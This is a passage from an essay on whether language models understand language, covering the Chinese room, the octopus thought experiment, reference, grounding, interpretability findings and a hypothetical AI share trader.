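Researchers have long disagreed about whether language models can understand anything. In 2023, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described the field as evenly split. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, about half agreed that a system trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some nontrivial sense. The disagreement continues in 2026. Brunnermeier writes that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, understood the game more deeply than Lee did. Alaswad and colleagues accept that language models represent some facts about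 the world, but argue that these representations remain fragile because nothing in the models' training forces them to be causally consistent.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a computer cannot understand language dates from 1980. John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out answers so good that they assume a Chinese speaker is inside. His target was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really does understand language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

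1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is about understanding rather than representation. Searle could also run the Bayesian market maker by hand, multiplying the odds by 1.5 whenever a certain mark came under the door. The number on his notepad would track the share's worth even if he didn't know that the mark stood for a purchase or that the number had anything to do with shares.

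The most common answer, known as the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's view that it is ridiculous to think a person doesn't understand Chinese but "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper might". Searle also pointed out that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger.

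The philosopher David Cole replied that there might then be two minds in one head. Suppose someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The program would produce the answers, and they wouldn't describe Searle. If anything understands these questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them doesn't show that nothing does. Another philosopher, Jack Copeland, gave the more ordinary example of catching a cricket ball, where parts of people's brains solve the necessary equations even if the people can't.

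The Chinese room shows that something can carry out every step of a program without understanding what the program is about. Neither the room nor the systems reply shows whether the running program itself understands anything. Searle's argument also leaves out how the program works. The rule book might be an enormous list of stored answers, or it might contain a detailed model of the things people ask about. That difference matters if understanding means grasping connections.

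It is also unclear what counts as part of an AI system that acts. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe such a system as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, calls other software and tracks the model's progress. The language-model trader learns its account balance only through such code. The model and harness together may therefore know the balance while the model alone does not.

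Defenders of the robot reply agree with Searle that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but they think one with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms could. People know what a hamburger is largely because they have seen and eaten one. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot and follow rules as before. Some of the symbols would now come from a camera, but he would have no way of knowing that.

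In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a similar point about neural networks. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far more information about hamburgers than one trained on text, but it would still have only the records of other people's contact with the world. Cameras and implants make the data richer, but this doesn't explain what makes the data, or anything a network computes from them, be about hamburgers.

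Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program understands Chinese without being conscious.

### Learning language from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate. Understanding an expression then means working out what the speaker is trying to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants the listener to open an actual window.

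In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

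The octopus handles small talk easily. When the islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. It might get away with replying "Cool idea, great job!", because the other islander often said that. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail, because a useful answer requires knowing what sticks and bears are like. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they asked it a similar question.

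Later models have undermined this prediction. Mollo and Millière had already noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text is irrelevant, so they cannot defend the prediction by arguing that the octopus heard only two people chatting, while a language model has trained on much of what has been written about ropes and levers.

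Bender and Koller's argument in principle is harder to test on current systems, which no longer train on text alone. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from data that link words to something else. They say a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub could not learn to run a program, because the code doesn't show what it does. But they accept that the tests programmers write alongside their code, which specify the right output for a given input, would partly provide that link if the designers equipped the model to recognise them. Many current systems take in images, run code and receive the results, and train on people's judgements of their answers. The language-model trader can send an order and find out the price at which it was filled. These links to the world, which the octopus lacked, don't establish that the trader understands what it has bought.

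### How words can refer to unfamiliar things

People often talk about things they have never encountered. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives the example of Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not have said anything about anyone.

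Luke has no experience of Peano, and his only substantial belief about him fits Gödel better. Mandelkern and Linzen use history to explain the difference, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they call an elm a beech, they are wrong, because their word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

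A language model's training text has the same kind of history. If the model belongs to the community of speakers, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, just as Luke's does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it belongs. One objection is that a speaker must at least intend to use the word as others do, and a model may have no intentions. They reply that young children refer to things without any clear idea of a community of speakers, so it would be unfair to demand more of a machine.

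This is a good answer to the claim that words need experience behind them, but it makes reference too easy to serve as a test of understanding, because Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

Mollo and Millière ask about a model's internal states as well as its words. Researchers often say that a representation needs "grounding", but they use the term in at least five senses. The table applies each sense to the word "share".

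| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | Actual shares in a company |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptions and movements | The look of a paper share certificate |
| Relational | Other words | "Dividend" and "shareholder" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word | A broker checking that a customer doesn't mean an option |
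| Epistemic | A store of information | A database of share prices |

Only referential grounding connects a representation directly to something in the world. Other kinds of grounding connect it to more representations, which need grounding in turn. Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on text can still have referential grounding, partly through testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts can refer to it because other people have passed the concept on to them.

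The other part of their argument is about training. After learning to predict text, many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, partly on truthfulness, and further training favours the kind they prefer. Mollo and Millière conclude that this gives the model the function of producing true statements. If it then describes a bankrupt company as solvent, it has failed at that function, even if those words were a likely continuation of the text.

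But the people who rank the answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them wrongly thought that a share split makes investors richer, training would favour that answer. So it is unclear whether the model's function is to give true answers or convincing ones, much as it was unclear whether the market maker's estimate represented demand or the share's worth. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also raises the possibility that a model might be just as successful without referential grounding, in which case its success would not be evidence of grounding. Mollo and Millière don't claim that grounded models understand language or anything else.

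### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three grades and look inside networks for evidence of each.

The lowest grade of understanding is having a concept, which means connecting the different forms one thing can take. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions of it in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges in general. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

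The next grade of understanding is connecting concepts into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of facts that change. Othello-GPT's internal board is their example of tracking changing facts. The highest grade is grasping a principle that unifies many facts. The network that predicted planetary orbits but got the forces wrong had accurate facts but had not grasped Newton's principle.

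The best example of a network that did find a principle is a small one that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because the sum is 126 and the count starts again after 113. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the new ones correctly. The researchers had penalised large weights, which favours one general method over thousands of stored answers.

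Inside, the network was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. To choose an answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$, it combined terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

for five different values of $k$. Every term equals 1 when $c$ is correct, but one term alone is not enough. If $k = 1$, an answer that is wrong by 1 still scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. If $k = 40$, that answer scores −0.61, but an answer that is wrong by 17 scores 0.99. The second wrong answer scores only 0.59 when $k = 1$, so adding the terms together makes the correct answer stand out.

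This network had clearly gone beyond memorising sums, since it had learned how numbers depend on one another and could handle new cases. It is harder to justify saying that it understood addition, because nothing connected its numbers to anything else. It couldn't count apples or tell when a problem called for adding.

Large language models also combine good methods with poor ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that put the sum near 92 and others that worked out its final digits. In some models, researchers have found a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements sound can override it. These models are less likely to accept a valid argument if it includes an absurd statement such as "All vegetations are institutions". Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix". They think that people use shortcuts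 too, but also try to replace them with a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that a language model can have real understanding and still not deserve the trust we normally place in someone who understands, because we can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it.

### What good performance can show

AI is increasingly good at finding mathematical proofs and writing them so that a computer can check every step, according to a 2026 work by the mathematician Terence Tao that Brunnermeier cites.

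A system can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist before, so new proofs are strong evidence against the view that AI systems only repeat what people have written. They are also some evidence that the systems have two parts of understanding, at least in mathematics, because they can follow how statements depend on one another and apply what they have learned to new cases. The evidence would be weaker if a system had tried a huge number of possible proofs and relied on other software to reject the bad ones.

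AI systems' success at finding proofs also weakens one argument for scepticism. Alaswad and colleagues argue that generating text one token at a time makes long reasoning unstable. If each step is right with probability $p$, then all $n$ steps are right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a system would get through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the system never finds and corrects its mistakes, and long proofs are possible because mathematicians and AI systems can check their work.

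However, mathematics is a poor test of whether words connect to things. Mollo and Millière point out that the meaning of a logical term such as "and" may consist entirely of its relations to other terms. If much of mathematics is like this, a system could understand it without any link to the physical world, whereas understanding a word like "factory" would require such a link.

A correct proof may not be enough for people, or the system that found it, to understand the result. If a computer verifies a proof that no mathematician can absorb, mathematicians know that the theorem is true but not why. Tao considers AI weak at explaining proofs and at fitting them into textbooks and wider theories. A system that explains a proof badly may still understand it, since some people understand a subject well and explain it badly. Trouble fitting a result into a wider theory is more direct evidence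 of limited understanding, because it suggests that the system grasps the steps of a proof better than their connection to the rest of mathematics.

Failures also need careful interpretation. In the text-based game that language models usually lost, Alaswad and colleagues saw them attempt invalid actions, lose track of the game's state and plan only a short way ahead. Losing track of the state is the most relevant to understanding, because a player who doesn't know the current state can't work out what a move will change. But people who understand a game also make such mistakes, and one game is a small test. The results are evidence that the models' understanding is limited, but they don't show that the models have no understanding.

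### Does the language-model trader understand what a share is?

On present evidence, a trading system built on a leading language model understands a good deal about shares, but it is much less clear that this understanding governs its trading. The answer depends on whether one tests its explanations, its inferences, its actions or what its words refer to.

Explaining something is the easiest ability to test, but it is also one of the easiest to imitate without understanding. A leading system can say that a share is part-ownership of a company and describe votes and dividends, but it may be repeating what it learned from thousands of texts with the same explanation. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and recalling facts but largely kept its ability to reason,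 so recitation and reasoning depend on partly different components. Failing to explain something doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. AlphaGo couldn't explain its 37th move in its second game against Lee, which was a good move even though it looked like a mistake to expert commentators.

Inference is a better test because the question can be new. Suppose a company has 10 million shares worth 100 each and sells 2 million new ones at 80. If nothing else changes, each share is now worth

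$$\frac{10 \times 100 + 2 \times 80}{12} \approx 96.67.$$

Someone who understands a share as a fraction of a company can see why the existing owners have lost money, and that they would have lost nothing if the new shares had sold for 100. A system that can find new mathematical proofs should easily work this out. Researchers could make the test stricter by changing the system's internal representation of the number of shares. Its answers about the price, the dividend per share and each owner's votes should all change to match, as Claude's answers did when Anthropic replaced its representation of France with that of China.

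A system could pass both tests and still trade as if it knew nothing about shares. Profits and losses in trading contests are weak evidence of this, since even a trader with a perfect understanding of shares may fail to beat the market. A share split, which misled the moving-average rule, would be a better test, because it halves the price without making anyone poorer. A language-model trader that had received the company's notice should not sell because of the split, and if it had already planned to sell its whole holding, it should now sell twice as many shares. Researchers could run the same test with news of a disaster that had really halved the company's value, and again with no news. If the trader's orders were the same in all three cases, its correct explanation of a split would have had no effect on its trading. Something like this happened in Wang's experiments, where the models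 sold shares after bad news at almost the same rate whether or not they could see the headlines.

The remaining question is whether the trader's words refer to things in the world. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a word's history of use determines what it refers to, and language models count as members of the community of speakers, then the trader's word "Ford" refers to the Ford Motor Company. Its orders are connected to the company more directly, because when it requests Ford shares, the brokerage buys them and the customer owns a little more of the company. But the same happens when the moving-average rule sends an order for Ford shares. The exchange's rules determine what an order is for, regardless of what the program that sent it understands.
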